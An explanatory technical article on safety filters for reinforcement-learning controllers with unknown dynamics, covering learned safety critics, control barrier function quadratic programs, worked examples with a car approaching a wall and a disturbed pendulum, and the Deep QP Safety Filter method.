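# Choosing a replacement action with a learned safety critic when the dynamics are unknown

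## What a safety filter and a learned safety critic are

A safety filter is a process that runs between a controller and the machine it drives. At each time step, the filter checks whether the controller's proposed action would lead to failure and, if so, replaces it with another. Researchers have built such filters for walking robots, robot arms, air traffic control and racing cars. The controller is often trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Such a controller can perform its task very well and still fail in ways its designers cannot rule out in advance.

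The task policy is the controller that pursues the task goal. A policy is any rule that maps the state of a system to an action. The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one instant, such as positions and velocities, and the action u is whatever the controller can set, such as a motor torque. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and passes on unchanged any proposed action that was already safe. Both properties depend on what makes a single action safe.

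### Harmless now, too late afterwards

A designer first chooses the failure set, which contains the states the system must never enter, and a margin function g(x) that is negative exactly in those states. The margin might be the height of a legged robot's torso above some minimum, or a car's distance to the wall in front of it.

The car is p = 2 m from the wall and rolls toward it at 1.5 m/s, so its velocity is v = -1.5 m/s. The controller sets an acceleration u between -1 and 1 m/s², where positive u brakes, and holds it for half a second before choosing again. The margin is g = p. If the controller picks u = -1, the car speeds up, and half a second later it is 1.125 m from the wall, so the margin is still positive. But the car now moves at 2 m/s and needs 2 m to stop even with the hardest braking, so it will hit the wall within about 0.7 s whatever the controller does.

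The lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, 2022) distinguish the failure set from the unsafe set, which contains the states from which the system can no longer avoid failure. The remaining states form the safe set, from which some behaviour avoids failure forever. One way to picture the safe set is to lengthen the horizon step by step, as *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. The first set contains all states outside the failure set. The next keeps only those from which some policy can stay out of failure for one more step, the one after that for two, and so on. The sets shrink toward the safe set. With half-second steps, the speeding car's state is in the one-step set, since full braking leaves it 0.25 m from the wall, but not in the two-step set.

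### The value of a state and the value of an action

A filter needs a number that reflects this whole future. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin that the system meets from x onward if it behaves as safely as possible from now on. It is at least zero exactly on the safe set. For the car the safest behaviour is full braking, which takes v²/2 metres, so while the car approaches the wall

V = p - v²/2 = 2 - 1.125 = 0.875.

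The car can stop with 0.875 m to spare. (Once it has stopped or is moving away, V is just p.)

Few systems allow such a formula. In general V satisfies a recursive equation, a Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the value of the next state x′. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on filters that work across different robots, uses it in this form:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(x′) }.

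If the system takes the best available action, the smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest margin after the next step. The policy that always takes this action is called the fallback policy, and its only purpose is to keep the system as safe as possible.

The safety Q-function attaches the same kind of number to an action. Q(x,u) is the smallest margin that the system meets if it takes u now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

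Q(x,u) = min{ g(x), V(x′) }, and V(x) = max over u of Q(x,u).

For the car, holding u for half a second gives a new distance of 1.25 + 0.125u and a new velocity of -1.5 + 0.5u. Put these into the formula for V and the result is

Q(u) = 0.125 + 0.875u - 0.125u².

| Action u | Distance after 0.5 s | Velocity after 0.5 s | Distance needed to stop | Q(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 (speed up) | 1.125 | -2.0 | 2.0 | -0.875 |
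| 0 (coast) | 1.25 | -1.5 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 (brake) | 1.375 | -1.0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The three actions differ clearly in Q but barely in distance. Q crosses zero at about u = -0.14, so a perfect filter would allow any acceleration above that value, including a little speeding up, and replace any below it.

V alone cannot rank actions. At the current state, V is 0.875 whether the task policy proposes to brake or to accelerate. To rank two actions by V, a filter needs the next state each one produces so that it can compare V there, and the next states in the table came from the equations of motion. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) learns Q because a state value identifies the states from which safety is possible but cannot evaluate candidate actions without access to the dynamics. Q already includes the step from x to x′, so once a designer has Q, ranking actions takes only arithmetic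 on x and u.

### What "unknown dynamics" permits

In this literature, "unknown dynamics" means that the designer can run the system but has no formula for the next state x′ that a filter could differentiate or solve for the action u. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats the system as a black box that takes the current state, an action and a disturbance such as a push, and returns the next state. The box may be the physical system or a simulator, and the designer may run it as often as time and damage allow and store the results. Without a formula, the designer cannot use the usual filters built on control barrier functions, which calculate from the equations of motion how fast a safety measure can fall.

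A simulator's code contains equations for the dynamics, but the filter doesn't use them. What counts as failure is still known, because the designer chooses g and can evaluate it at every state the system visits. Some designs train a world model, a network that predicts the effect of actions, while the others work from samples alone.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that learned safety values need a lot of data. This is a problem if the system must stay safe while it learns and has only a limited number of attempts. Training in a simulator removes most of that difficulty, but the critic then learns the simulator's physics rather than the real system's.

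### Learning Q from recorded transitions

V comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that traditionally solves the Bellman equation on a grid of states, using known dynamics. The computing time and memory required grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five variables. A robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities far exceeds that limit.

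Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, showed how to learn the value from experience. Each recorded transition consists of a state x, the action u that the system took there, the margin g(x) and the next state x′. From it the learner computes a target

y = (1 - γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q(x′,u′) }

and moves its current estimate of Q(x,u) toward y. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. No equation of motion appears, because the recorded x′ takes its place. With a neural network as the estimate, the result is a safety critic. Fisac and colleagues compared learned safety results with analytic and numerical solutions, and then went up to simulated systems with 18 state dimensions.

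With continuous actions, the maximum over u′ is hard to compute at every update. The usual remedy is to train a second network to output the action with the highest Q. That network also serves as the fallback policy.

The critic's target uses a discount factor γ below 1 because with γ = 1 it is the exact Bellman equation, which has too many solutions. For example, if the margin never falls below -5, a critic that returns -5 for every state and action satisfies the equation, and learning can get stuck there. For any γ below 1, the update is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different estimates shrinks the largest gap between them by at least the factor γ. Repeated updates therefore lead to one answer.

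That answer differs from the true Q. Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 - γ, the episode ends now and only the present margin counts. A crash several steps ahead therefore counts for less, since the episode may end before it happens. The present margin is never smaller than the true safety value, so mixing it in can only raise the estimate, and a discounted critic can accept actions that end in failure.

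In the car example, discounting can change the sign of Q. If the car speeds up for half a second and then brakes fully, its margins at half-second intervals are 2, 1.125, 0.25, -0.375, -0.75 and -0.875. The true Q is the last of these. The discounted value is about -0.81 with γ = 0.99 and about -0.27 with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.8 it is about +0.23, so the filter would allow the action and the car would hit the wall. A factor of 0.8 is less extreme than it may seem, because the effect depends on the horizon in seconds, which is roughly the step length divided by 1 - γ. The horizon is 2.5 s here, and 2 s for a robot that acts fifty times a second with γ = 0.99.

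The common practice is to raise γ toward 1 during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *λ-Reachability* that this makes the answer more accurate but weakens the contraction, which makes the update less stable. Their method takes the worst margin over a random number n of recorded steps, then includes the critic's estimate of what follows with a probability that falls as n grows. One parameter sets how far ahead the targets reach, and a separate one keeps the update a contraction. On simulated and real humanoid robots, this method located the edge of the safe set better than the one-step discounted update did.

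El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, instead multiply the margin itself by a positive factor that shrinks with time. A positive factor cannot change the margin's sign, so the boundary between safe and unsafe stays exact. But if this method is applied to avoiding failure over an unlimited future, the discounted margin fades toward zero along any safe path. Every safe state then gets the value 0, and the critic no longer distinguishes avoiding failure narrowly from avoiding it comfortably. This is a serious loss for a filter that has to choose among several safe actions.

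Even with these corrections, the critic can still make the ordinary errors of a neural network trained on limited data. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a favourable value from their critic as a practical estimate of safety, not a formal certificate. They also keep old unsafe and near-boundary transitions in the training data, because the task policy stops producing them as it improves.

### Which future the critic measures

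Two critics can give opposite verdicts on the same action and both be right, because they measure different futures.

The Q defined above is the value of taking u and then doing everything possible to avoid failure. This definition suits a filter that can switch to a good fallback policy at any moment, and it permits the most actions. For systems that face disturbances, Oh and colleagues include the worst admissible disturbance in the definition, so that Q becomes the margin the fallback can maintain against an opponent acting at every step.

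A critic can instead measure what happens if a particular policy stays in charge after u. Its target then uses the action that policy would choose instead of the maximum over u′. Suppose the car's policy always brakes at half strength, u = 0.5. The car then needs v² metres to stop instead of v²/2, and the value of coasting for half a second drops from 0.125 to -1. Under this critic, the car must brake at about 0.69 or harder right now. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) train such a critic alongside the policy it measures. They note that the safe set of any one policy lies inside the largest safe set. A filter that uses a policy's own critic therefore intervenes earlier than necessary if a better fallback is available, but the early intervention is correct if none is. The distinction between the two kinds of critic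 is less clear in practice, because a critic whose targets take u′ from a learned fallback network partly measures that network, with whatever faults it has.

Other critics estimate the probability of failure. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) defines safety as keeping the probability of a catastrophic failure below a chosen threshold, and the filter accepts an action when the estimate is low enough. Such a critic can learn from a record of whether the system failed, which helps when nobody can define a sensible margin, but it does not measure distance from failure. In the car example nothing is random, so once the later policy is fixed the probability is either 0 or 1, and a stop one centimetre from the wall scores the same as a stop one metre away. With ice on the road, the probability could fall between 0 and 1, and someone would have to choose the threshold. A threshold of 5 percent allows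 an action after which, by the critic's estimate, up to one run in twenty ends in failure. The 2025 paper by Oh and colleagues requires the probability to be exactly zero for systems in which a single failure is unacceptable.

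## Why the barrier-function quadratic program needs a model of the dynamics

When the equations of motion are known, a filter can replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) presents this approach with cars as the intended application. At every time step, the method solves a small optimization problem that limits how fast a safety measure, the control barrier function (CBF), may fall. The equations of motion appear in several places in that problem, and a learned critic can replace them in only some of those places.

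### From a barrier to one linear inequality

A CBF is a smooth function h of the state that is at least zero on some set containing no failure states. At every state in that set, at least one available action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ -αh.

The designer chooses the gain α, which is a positive number. (The general definition allows any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.) The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the set, but only slowly near the edge and not at all at h = 0. A system that starts in the set and always satisfies the condition therefore never leaves the set.

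To check the condition, a filter has to know how dh/dt depends on the action. Most of the CBF literature assumes control-affine dynamics,

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

in which f is the drift, the motion that happens whatever the controller does, and g is the effect of each unit of action on each state variable. (In this section g always means this effect and not the margin function.) By the chain rule,

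dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x) u,

where the gradient ∇h lists how much h changes with each state variable. At a given state everything here except u is a known number, so the safety condition becomes a single linear inequality, b·u ≥ c, with b = ∇h·g and c = -∇h·f - αh. The definition of a CBF does not require control-affine dynamics. As Tabbara and Sibai (2024), in *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, point out, researchers usually add the assumption to get linear constraints.

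The filter then looks for the action u that minimizes |u - u_task|², the squared distance to the task policy's proposal, subject to b·u ≥ c and to the limits of the actuators. This is a quadratic program (QP). Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, put the speed at which a computer can solve it at around a thousand times a second. With only one constraint and no actuator limits, it doesn't even need a solver. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give the solution as a formula, which in its simplest form is

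u = u_task if b·u_task ≥ c, and otherwise u = u_task + (c - b·u_task) b / |b|².

The inequality divides the action space along a flat boundary. If the proposed action violates the inequality, the formula moves it to the nearest point on that boundary.

For the car that rolls toward the wall, the state is (p, v), the drift is f = (v, 0) because distance changes at the rate v, and g = (0, 1) because the action changes only the velocity. The safety value from the previous section can serve as the barrier: h = p - v²/2 = 0.875. Its gradient is (1, -v) = (1, 1.5), so

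dh/dt = -1.5 + 1.5u.

With a gain of 1, the condition is -1.5 + 1.5u ≥ -0.875, or u ≥ 0.417. If the task policy proposes u = -1, the filter outputs 0.417, which is moderate braking. The filter also replaces coasting (u = 0), although the car could coast for another half second and still stop in time. Raising the gain to 2 lowers the bound to -0.167 and allows coasting, but the car must then brake harder later.

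The barrier has to suit both the dynamics and the actuators. Suppose the designer uses the distance itself, h = p. Its gradient is (1, 0), so b = 0 and the action drops out of the inequality, leaving -1.5 ≥ -2. This is true for every u, including full acceleration toward the wall. If the car keeps its speed, the inequality becomes false for every u inside 1.5 m, and even braking can't satisfy it. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that b is never zero where the proposal needs correction if the barrier is a strict CBF, meaning that some action always satisfies the condition with a margin.

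Actuator limits cause a different failure. The barrier p - v²/2 requires full braking of 1 m/s² at the edge of the safe set. If the brakes can deliver only 0.8 m/s², no available action meets the condition there and the QP is infeasible. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen et al., 2026) identifies the states where such conflicts between safety and actuator limits can arise in linear systems. Even when the dynamics are known, someone has to find a function that satisfies the condition at every state in its set, and there is no general method for doing that by hand.

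### A critic supplies the gradient but not the motion

Reachability analysis is one way to construct the barrier. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) observe in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* that the safety value V satisfies the CBF condition, dV/dt ≥ -αV, wherever it has a gradient. This is because the safest action keeps dV/dt at or above zero, and -αV is at most zero inside the safe set. V also covers the largest possible safe set, whereas a barrier made by hand often covers only part of it. Since a learned critic approximates V, it seems natural to use the critic as the barrier in the QP.

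| Term in the inequality | Value for the car | Does a learned V supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0.875 | Yes |
| ∇h | (1, 1.5) | Yes, by differentiating the network |
| f | (-1.5, 0) | No |
| g | (0, 1) | No |

The second row is easy to compute, because the software that trains neural networks can also calculate the gradient of the output with respect to the state. The last two rows, f and g, are harder to obtain. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts a trained value function into such a QP and computes ∇V by automatic differentiation, but still takes f and g from a model of the robot. Recorded transitions can't directly replace that model. The change in V between x and x′ gives an estimate of dV/dt for the action the system took, but a filter also needs dV/dt for actions the system did not take.

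A wrong model can give the wrong bound on the action even if V is perfect. Suppose the car's brakes are worn, so that u = 1 now gives only 0.8 m/s². A critic trained on the worn car would learn V = p - v²/1.6, which is 0.594 at the current state, and the correct bound would be u ≥ 0.604. A filter that combines this V with the factory value g = (0, 1) calculates u ≥ 0.483. At u = 0.483, V falls at 0.775 m/s, which exceeds the 0.594 m/s that the condition permits.

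A designer who can bound the model's error can tighten the inequality to allow for it. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), which uses a similar QP for stability, shows that an error in a learned drift term shifts the calculated rate by at most the error times a bound on the steepness of the certificate function. But the error bound is itself knowledge of the dynamics, so for a system known only through samples, the designer would have to estimate it from data as well.

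### When the constraint is no longer linear

Even when the dynamics are known, the filter is not a QP if the action enters them nonlinearly. For example, the car's action could be a brake pedal position u between 0 and 1 instead of an acceleration command. If the wheels begin to lock when the driver presses too hard, the deceleration might be 4u(1 - u), which peaks at 1 m/s² with the pedal halfway down. This is the same maximum braking as before, so V is unchanged and the filter still requires a deceleration of at least 0.417 m/s², which now means a pedal position between about 0.12 and 0.88. A single linear inequality can bound u on only one side, so it cannot express this condition. The filter would have to solve a nonlinear problem, and for that it would need the curve 4u(1 - u).

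Discrete time removes the linearity even from control-affine systems. A digital controller holds each action for a whole time step, and the natural condition is then that the barrier at the next state keeps at least a set fraction of its present value. The next state of the original car is linear in u, but V contains the square of the velocity, so the value after the step is the quadratic from the previous section,

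Q(u) = 0.125 + 0.875u - 0.125u².

With gain 1, the continuous condition lets V shrink to about 0.61 of its value over a half-second step, from 0.875 to 0.531. The QP's action, u = 0.417, meets that condition at the start of the step, but the car holds the action while its velocity changes, and V ends at 0.468. To end the step with V at 0.531, the car must brake at 0.50. Shorter steps reduce this error, so many designers run the continuous QP at high frequency and accept the small error that remains.

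The car's quadratic is still easy to solve, because it curves downward and the permitted accelerations form a single interval. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2025) explains that for control-affine dynamics the problem is convex only if h is concave, meaning dome-shaped. In a convex problem, a solver cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local optimum. Many ordinary collision problems are not convex. A robot heading for a round pillar may pass on the left or the right, but the average of those two actions leads into the pillar, so the safe actions do not form a convex set. Usevitch and colleagues restore convexity by replacing each obstacle, at every step, with a flat wall through the nearest point, using the obstacle's known shape as well as f and g.

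A neural network need not be concave in the next state, let alone linear in the action. But its safety Q-function already accounts for the step from x to x′, so a filter can use a Q-constraint, which requires Q(x,u) to be at least a set fraction of V(x). This filter does not need f or g, but it lacks the quick and reliable solution that the linear inequality provided.

### Flat and wrong gradients

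The QP relies on the barrier's gradient more than on its value, and training a critic to match target values does not ensure that its gradient is right. Even the exact V can lack a gradient in places. If a robot faces an obstacle head-on and swerving left is exactly as good as swerving right, V has a crease there, and the gradients on its two sides point to opposite actions. Choi and colleagues note that V has a gradient almost everywhere, so these places are rare, but a robot aimed at the middle of an obstacle will drive along one.

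A flat critic is a more practical worry. When the margin comes from a classifier that labels states only as failed or not failed, V can stay near its maximum across most of the safe set and drop abruptly at the edge. On the flat part, ∇V is close to zero, the inequality reduces to 0 ≥ -αV, and every action passes. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) showed this on a simple simulated car in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. All the actions they sampled received similarly high values, even though they calculated the value on a grid, which ruled out the dynamics and the learning as causes. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) replaces a classifier with an unbounded signed barrier to keep the gradient from vanishing.

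Gradients can also be wrong where the value is not flat. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) compares learned value functions for a quadrotor and finds severe ripples near a sharp-cornered safety boundary in one that uses a network built from sine functions. A ripple that barely changes the value can still ruin the filter. Suppose the car's critic has an error of at most 2 cm that oscillates with velocity, one full wave for every 0.1 m/s. Its slope with respect to velocity is then wrong by as much as 1.26. At the current state the true slope is 1.5, so the network may return anything from 0.24 to 2.76. With a slope of 2.76, the QP accepts u = 0.23, roughly half the braking needed. With a slope of 0.24, it requires u = 2.57, which the car cannot deliver. The same 2 cm error would barely affect a filter that switches to the fallback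 only when V reaches zero.

### The disturbed pendulum

A benchmark with known equations makes it possible to compare a learned value with barriers made by hand. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, introduced it as an example: a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod, balanced upright by a torque u while an unknown horizontal force F pushes it with up to 2 N. With θ the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity,

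dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = 10 sin θ + u/2 + (F/2) cos θ.

The filter tightens the CBF inequality by a term proportional to the assumed size of the disturbance. When the assumed size was half the true size, the pendulum left the safe set. When it was double, the pendulum stayed safe but used an unnecessarily small part of the set.

Oh and colleagues took over this pendulum in their 2026 paper, limited the torque to 20 N·m in either direction and defined failure as a tilt of more than 60 degrees. They compared three barriers. The first is the one from Alan and colleagues,

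h = 1 - 16θ² - 8θω - 4ω²,

which is positive inside a small ellipse. Its design assumed unlimited torque, so Oh and colleagues treat it only as a heuristic. The second they derived for the limited torque, from the manoeuvre of always pushing at full strength against the motion:

h = cos θ - 1/2 - k ω², with k ≈ 0.52.

This barrier is a valid robust CBF. The third barrier is a safety value trained by reinforcement learning against an adversary that controls the push. For reference, the true largest safe set was also calculated on a grid.

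The hand-made barriers exclude many safe states. For a pendulum at rest, the ellipse includes tilts up to about 14 degrees, while the analytic barrier includes tilts up to the full 60. In the plane of angle and velocity, the analytic set has about seven times the area of the ellipse, but it still leaves out states that are clearly safe. For example, if a pendulum leans 50 degrees to one side and swings back toward upright at 2 rad/s, full torque would stop it within ten degrees despite any permitted push, and could then hold it there. Yet the analytic barrier is strongly negative in this state. Velocity enters the formula only as ω², so the formula gives the same value whether the pendulum is swinging back or falling further. The learned value has no such restriction on its form, and its safe set nearly matched the one from the grid.

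Oh and colleagues then started 20 simulated runs near the edge of each barrier's safe set, with the push that was worst for that filter. All three filters kept the pendulum from failing in every run, so the learned value did not make the filter succeed more often, but it did let the pendulum move within a larger region. The ellipse does not account for the torque limit, but its success is not surprising, because holding the pendulum still at 14 degrees against the strongest push takes only about 7 of the 20 N·m available, compared with about 18 at 60 degrees.

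The larger set comes from using a reachability value, and the grid calculation produced the same set from the equations. Learning made it possible to approximate this set from transitions alone, which matters for systems too large for a grid. Unlike the analytic barrier, the network comes with no proof. The evidence for it is its agreement with the grid and those 20 runs.

### Learning the missing terms from safe demonstrations

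The f and g that the QP needs can also be learned. Castañeda and colleagues do this for systems observed only through camera images. Their in-distribution barrier function is meant to keep the system near the states in a set of safe demonstrations, and it is trained without any recorded failures.

The method first compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, from which a second network can reconstruct the image. A dynamics model then predicts how the latent state changes, and the designers force it into the form

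dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

with one network for f and another for g. However complicated these networks are, the action enters linearly, so the filter remains a QP. The barrier is a further network B, and three penalties shape it during training. B should be positive at demonstrated states and negative at states outside the demonstrations, and each demonstrated action should satisfy the CBF condition under the learned f and g.

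The data contain no unsafe states, so the method has to generate some. It trains a model to imitate the demonstrators and draws random actions at demonstrated states. When the imitation model rates an action as very unlikely, the dynamics model predicts the state one time step later, and the method treats that state as unsafe.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations, with task controllers that ignored the obstacles. In the first, a round robot crossed a room with a square block in the middle, seen from above. The filter reduced the time the robot spent in collision or outside the room from 46.7 to 0.28 percent. In the second, a car with a forward camera drove through a corridor with four right-angle turns, and the filter reduced the time in collision from 81 to 1.56 percent. A simpler filter, which chose the action nearest to the controller's that was likely enough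 under the imitation model, reached 2.48 and 8.78 percent at its strictest setting and changed the controller's actions considerably more. Likely actions can still lead to unsafe states a few steps later, which the barrier condition is meant to prevent.

These results assume that the latent dynamics are close to control-affine. This was a reasonable assumption for the robot in the room, whose two actions were its velocities in two directions, but making it for the brake pedal above would give a wrong g. The method also makes no allowance for error in the learned f and g. The demonstrations must contain no state from which failure is already inevitable, and Castañeda and colleagues collected the driving data by hand to ensure this. Because the method treats unfamiliar as unsafe, it may treat the states that a harmless action leads to as unsafe if no demonstrator used that action. The penalties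 apply only at the training points, so, as Castañeda and colleagues state, their filter does not guarantee that the system stays in any particular set.

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, relax one of these assumptions by training on unsafe trajectories as well as safe ones. Their method samples actions at safe states, predicts the next states with a learned control-affine model and lowers the barrier at those predictions, while the recorded labels keep it high at familiar safe states. This replaces the use of an imitation model to decide which states count as unsafe. In four simulated environments, their filters did better than in-distribution barrier functions at staying safe without sacrificing the task. The method still relies on the learned f and g, both to train the barrier and to run the QP. But the QP itself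 uses only b and c, and *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns such coefficients directly, without modelling the dynamics.

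## Deep QP Safety Filter: learning the quadratic program's coefficients from data

The barrier-function QP multiplies the gradient of V by the motion f(x) + g(x)u, but the filter uses only the product, dV/dt. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) therefore trains one network to output V and a second to output dV/dt as a linear function of the action. The filter still solves a QP at every step, but without needing f or g separately.

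### The rate of change as a line in the action

For control-affine dynamics, dV/dt is a constant plus a term linear in u. Kim and Kim write it as

dV/dt = a(x)u - max over u′ of a(x)u′ + b(x).

Here a(x) stands for the product ∇V·g, with one number per actuator, and the maximum is over all actions the actuators can deliver. In this section, a and b are outputs of the second network, and c(x) is the margin. If u is the best available action, the first two terms cancel and the rate is b(x), so b is the fastest rate at which V can rise. The true value of b is known in most states, because wherever V is below the present margin, the safest action holds V constant and b is zero. Where V equals the margin, b is zero or more.

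For the car 2 m from the wall, a is 1.5, the maximum is 1.5 at full braking and b is 0. The rate is 1.5u - 1.5, as the equations of motion gave. The filter then minimizes |u - u_task|² within the action limits, subject to

a(x)u - max over u′ of a(x)u′ + b(x) + αV(x) ≥ 0.

With α = 1 this again requires u ≥ 0.417. The method also handles the car with worn brakes, for which the factory value of g gave too weak a bound. Exact networks for the worn car would return V = 0.594 and a = 1.5, because the steeper gradient of V offsets the weaker brakes. The filter would then compute the correct bound of 0.604.

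### Training both networks on recorded steps

A recorded step shows how much V changed under one action, while the filter needs the rate for every action. The linear form closes that gap, because two different actions at the same state determine the whole line. For the car, with steps of half a second:

| Action u | V after the step | Change in V per second | The line 1.5u - 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
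| -1 (speed up) | -0.875 | -3.5 | -3.0 |
| 0 (coast) | 0.125 | -1.5 | -1.5 |
| 1 (brake) | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

Coasting and braking fall exactly on the line. Speeding up deviates from it because half a second is a long step, and a shorter step reduces the deviation. In practice the system rarely visits the same state twice, so the network fits a(x) across neighbouring states. This requires data with varied actions, so Kim and Kim feed random commands into the filter while it learns.

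Each network has its own loss, the mean squared difference between its output and a target. Write δt for the step length, λ for the rate of discounting and γ = e^(-λδt) for the discount factor over one step. If the margin changes little during the step, the target for the second network is

[ min{ c′, (1 - γ)c′ + γ(V(x′) + δt·b(x′)) } - V(x) ] / δt,

where c′ is the margin at the next state. When V(x′) is below c′, the terms in γ and b nearly cancel, and what remains is the change in V per second, as in the table. The target for V is

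min{ c, (1 - γ)c + γV(x′) } - δt·q(x,u), with q(x,u) = min{ c - V(x), dV/dt + λ(c - V(x)) }.

The first part is the discounted target from the first section, which measures the value of the recorded action. If that action was not the safest, this value is too low a target for V. The quantity q, which is never positive, is the loss in value per second caused by the action, and subtracting δt·q adds that loss back. When the car coasts, V falls to 0.125 and q is -1.5, so without discounting the target is 0.125 + 0.75 = 0.875, the correct value of the original state. V can therefore learn from any action, and training needs no separate fallback network to search for the best one.

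Kim and Kim prove that each network's update is a contraction with factor γ while the other network stays fixed. The proof does not cover training both networks together. To stabilize joint training, they compute the targets from slowly updated copies of the networks. They also lower λ during training, which raises γ from about 0.905 to 0.9999.

Dividing by a short step magnifies errors in V. With steps of 0.01 s, an error of one millimetre in the difference between V(x′) and V(x) becomes an error of 0.1 m/s in the rate. So ripples in V are still a danger with the second network, although fitting one smooth function to many transitions should average some of them out.

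### What the designer still has to know

The system must be control-affine, but f and g can be unknown. The designer must be able to measure the margin at every step, but does not need a formula for it. The action limits must be known linear inequalities, because both the QP and the maximum in the rate formula use them.

For systems that are not control-affine, Kim and Kim suggest treating the rate of change of u as the input. In the brake-pedal example, where the deceleration is 4u(1 - u), the pedal position u would join the distance and velocity in the state, and the new action w would be the speed at which the pedal moves. Since du/dt = w, the dynamics are linear in w however complicated the effect of u is. But the pedal's limits become limits on the state, so the margin has to include them, and w needs limits of its own. The filter can no longer jump to a new pedal position, so it has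 to begin braking earlier, which lowers V. Kim and Kim do not test this, since their systems respond to forces and torques, which already enter the dynamics linearly.

### From the double integrator to Hopper

The first test system, the double integrator, is the car with a wall on each side. The action is an acceleration, and the position must stay between -1.4 and 1.4. The exact solution is known, so Kim and Kim could compare the learned V, a and b with the true functions. The networks converged to the true functions for all four step lengths tested, from 0.1 down to 0.005 s, and reproduced the jumps in a where V has a crease. This is the best evidence that dividing by δt does little harm, though only for a system with two state variables.

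Deep QP Safety Filter tests the gain α on an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on a cart. The cart had to stay within 1 unit of the centre and the rod within 0.2 radians of upright, while the command switched from full force in one direction to full force in the other. The cart accelerated and braked much harder with α = 5 than with α = 0.5, and the system stayed safe with both values. The designer can change α after training because neither network depends on it.

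Kim and Kim used the other two systems to test the filter around a controller that was still learning. The inverted double pendulum has two hinged rods on a cart, and its rewards were deliberately chosen to conflict with safety, one encouraging distance from the centre and the other speed. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that was rewarded for moving forward but had to keep its torso above 0.7 m and within 0.2 radians of upright. They trained the controllers with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared five versions: PPO alone, PPO with an adjustable penalty for violations (PPO-Lagrangian), and PPO behind each of three filters. The filters were their own, a variant of it that switched to the safest action whenever V fell below 0.2, and an earlier learned linear constraint described below.

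In all three tasks, the controller trained with the QP filter failed far less often during training than the baselines and reached higher rewards sooner. Kim and Kim show this in training curves but don't give failure counts. Because the switching version did poorly, they conclude that switching filters are unsuitable for such unstable systems, but they tried only one threshold. Learning the filter also involves failures, since its training episodes end when the margin turns negative. A designer can reuse the filter for several tasks without repeating those failures, because it is learned without using the reward.

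Hopper does not meet the method's assumptions. Its velocity jumps when the foot hits the ground, so no smooth f and g describe the motion. The filter worked anyway, probably because the networks learn from differences over whole time steps, which smooth out the impact.

### When the program has no solution

The action that maximizes a(x)u makes the left side of the constraint equal to b(x) + αV(x), so the QP is feasible exactly when that sum is at least zero. With exact, undiscounted networks, this holds throughout the safe set, where V and b are both at least zero. In practice, the sum can be negative because of network error or because the state is already outside the safe set. Any remaining discount also makes b slightly negative, which leaves a thin infeasible band at the edge of the safe set.

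After training, Kim and Kim counted infeasible programs over a million filter calls on each system. They found none on the double integrator or either pendulum, but 0.2343 percent of the calls on Hopper produced one. Several of these calls may belong to the same stumble, so the percentage is not a fall rate.

When the QP is infeasible, the filter ignores the task policy and applies the action that maximizes a(x)u. By the network's estimate, this action raises V fastest, or at least slows its fall. The choice is greedy because it depends only on the current rate of change. For the car, it is full braking, the same action a perfect fallback policy would take. If each actuator has independent limits, the filter pushes each one to an end of its range, determined by the sign of the corresponding entry of a. When that entry is close to zero, a small error in it can select the opposite end. The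 fallback therefore depends on the same network whose errors may have made the program infeasible.

### Learning the inequality without a value

In *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024) use a network that maps each state directly to the coefficients of one linear inequality on the action, without a safety value. The inequality's boundary, called the discriminating hyperplane, separates the actions the filter accepts from those it rejects. The inequality from a CBF is a special case of this one.

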